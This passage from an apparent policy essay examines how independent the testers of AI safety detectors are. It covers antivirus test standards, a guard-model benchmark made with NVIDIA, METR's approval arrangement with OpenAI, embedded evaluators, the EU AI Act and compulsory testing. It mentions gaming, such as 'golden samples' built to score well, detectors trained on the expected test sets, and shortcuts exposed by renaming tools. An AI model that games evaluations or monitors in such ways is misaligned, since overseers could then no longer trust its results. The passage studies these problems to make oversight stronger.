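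The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include security companies and test laboratories, has a procedure of this kind. Its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) requires a tester to disclose material conflicts of interest and to notify every company whose product it may test at least five business days before the test starts. Companies can comment publicly on the plan and the results, and the tester may let them examine the evidence and dispute its findings. A tester can include a product even if the company chooses not to participate. The standard uses the term "golden sample" for a version made to do well in a test and not distributed to ordinary users, like the one Qihoo submitted.

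The companies being tested had a large part in writing these rules. Of the 15 people listed in the working group for this version, ten worked for security companies and two for test laboratories. NSS Labs, which had contributed to an earlier version, sued AMTSO and three security companies in 2018. It claimed the companies were using the standard to keep away testers they didn't like. NSS Labs (2019) dropped the case the following year, so no court ruled on the claim. AMTSO called the suit "disruptive, expensive, and without merit", according to SearchSecurity (2019).

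AMTSO warns that its standard covers only the transparency and fairness of the testing process and doesn't ensure accurate results. A laboratory could follow every rule and still choose unrepresentative malware. Advance notice gives a company time to correct mistakes, but also time to prepare for the test. The standard is still in use despite these limits, and AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026) follows a template that refers to version 1.3.

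Current practice has partly solved the problem of settings. In *Advanced Threat Protection* (2025), AV-Comparatives tested business products against 15 targeted attacks. It invited companies to configure their own products and published every important change from the defaults. CrowdStrike switched nearly everything on at the "Extra Aggressive" level and blocked all 15 attacks, while NetSecurity kept the defaults and blocked nine. A customer who wants CrowdStrike's result can copy its settings, but Qihoo's customers couldn't have copied Qihoo's settings without knowing about them.

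AV-Comparatives also uses the same configuration for every test in a series, including the false-alarm and speed tests. A company that chooses aggressive settings to catch more attacks therefore has to accept any extra false alarms. Safety detectors need the same rule, which would have required the Qwen Team to choose either strict or loose mode for all its test sets.

Companies still decide whether to enter. AV-Comparatives describes the six participants as confident in their products, and all six blocked at least eight attacks, the number required for certification. These results don't show how the absent products would have done. In a separate test of resistance to tampering, AV-Comparatives (2025) withheld the names of products that failed. That makes it easier to persuade companies to take part, but it brings back selective publication, because the laboratory now withholds the bad results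 on the companies' behalf.

### A guard-model comparison made with NVIDIA

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares 15 models, four of which are NVIDIA's own guard models. Artificial Analysis made the comparison "in partnership with NVIDIA" but states that it did the analysis independently, as it normally does. It doesn't explain what the partnership involved, whether NVIDIA paid, who proposed the test sets or whether NVIDIA could have stopped publication.

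Much of the comparison is more open than developers' own tables. Every model classified the same 7,232 prompts, all from public collections. Artificial Analysis published the instructions it gave each model and reported detection rates and false alarms separately. Anyone with suitable computers can re-run the openly released models and check the results, so NVIDIA would have risked exposure if it had pressed for a false score for one of them.

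A sponsor could have more influence over choices that are honest but favourable to it. The headline figure is the average F1 over three test sets, weighted equally, so one of XSTest's 450 prompts counts about 11 times as much as one of ToxicChat's 5,083. A different weighting could change the detectors' ranking. The comparison covers only prompts, not responses, which suits detectors that are better at prompts. All three test sets are old enough for developers to have trained on them.

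The tester's settings can also affect a detector's score. Artificial Analysis ran NVIDIA's models with NVIDIA's own instructions. For the OpenAI, IBM and Google detectors that take a safety policy, it wrote the policy itself, and those companies might have written better ones. It disclosed that it gave Google's ShieldGemma a wider definition of danger than the four categories Google advertises. Its description of the method doesn't specify whether Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label counted as unsafe. Judging by the Qwen Team's results on ToxicChat, that choice alone could change the average over the three test sets by 4.6 points.

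None of this is evidence that NVIDIA influenced the result. A tester without a sponsor would have had to make the same choices. But readers could trust those choices more if Artificial Analysis had published the terms of the partnership and fixed the test sets, weights and settings before running any model.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Developers can influence testers in ways other than payment. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although companies have given it free access to models and computing credits. For its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. METR disclosed this condition and noted that it hadn't applied to its other reports.

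OpenAI had a good reason to ask for approval, since it had shared sensitive information that most outside testers never see. But a company that can refuse approval, or refuse access next time, has some power over a tester even if it pays nothing. An unpaid evaluator may worry about losing access to the model, just as auditors under Gujarat's old system worried about losing a client's fee.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded third-party evaluators, meaning outside testers who work within the company, and OpenAI pledged to match the commitment. Such evaluators could see every test a developer runs on a safety detector, including the ones it abandons. They could then learn how many tests, $k$, the developer picked its published results from, which no outside test can reveal. They could also compare the version under test with the one that customers use.

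Working so closely with a company may make it harder to criticise. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. In their own study, however, the same audit firms reported much more honestly once their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, while an embedded evaluator might share an office with the developers for months.

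How independent embedded evaluators are will depend on the terms they work under. An evaluator whom the company can dismiss, and who needs its permission to publish, would be in a weaker position than a Gujarat auditor under the reformed rules. A stronger arrangement would give evaluators a fixed term, pay them from a fund that several companies support, and let them publish error rates without approval. The company could remove only details that would help attackers. A second team could repeat a random sample of the evaluators' work.

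### What the EU's AI Act and the White House accord cover

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring or marking exams, to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. This duty usually wouldn't cover a guard model around an ordinary chatbot. If a high-risk system contains a detector, the duty applies to the system as a whole, so the provider might state an overall accuracy without giving the detector's two error rates.

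The duty also does little to make the tester independent, because for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, providers assess their own compliance without an outside body. An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

In the United States, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The external auditor could examine a company's detectors, but those three commitments don't require the company to publish error rates. If each company also picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's old system,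 except that nobody will be able to strike off auditors who file false reports.

### What compulsory testing would cost

If a law required every developer to have its detector tested, buyers could learn more from a missing result, even if the law didn't require publication. This is because a developer with a bad result could no longer pass for one that hadn't tested. The law would help only buyers who noticed that a result was missing.

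Delay is the most serious safety drawback of requiring a test before every update. When a new jailbreak spreads, a developer may be able to retrain its detector within days, but users would remain exposed until the test was done. A regulator could instead let updates go out immediately and test a random selection of versions later. Suppose a developer releases 20 versions a year and the tester examines four. If the developer cut corners on one version, it would have a 20% chance of discovery, the same chance that each auditor's reading had in Gujarat. If it cut corners on five, the chance of discovering at least one would be about 72%.

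Compulsory tests would also give developers a reason to train their detectors on whatever they expect the tester to use, and to neglect harms that the test leaves out. AMTSO similarly warns, on behalf of antivirus companies, that unfair tests draw effort away from detecting threats. Using new prompts for each round would make memorisation harder, much as renaming the tools exposed Tencent's shortcuts. Developers could still concentrate on the harm categories in the test, so those would also have to change from time to time.

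Small developers would find a fixed fee hardest to pay. OpenAI could afford a $50,000 test, but a university group that gives its detector away might stop releasing it. Developers can share the cost of writing and labelling the prompts, which is much of the total. If a prompt set cost $200,000 (an invented figure) and 40 developers used it, each would owe $5,000. Developers could instead pay into a common pool in proportion to their revenue, with no fee for free detectors. The pool would also weaken the financial tie between developer and tester, as one did in Gujarat.

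A lottery needs enough qualified testers. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, and measuring water pollution is a standard skill. Far fewer organisations can test an activation probe or judge whether a chemistry answer is dangerous. If only three laboratories could do the work, a developer would soon know all of them, and each would have much to lose by offending a large developer. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn how a client works. A detector's tester might stay for two or three years before the next draw, as long as the developer couldn't end the assignment early.
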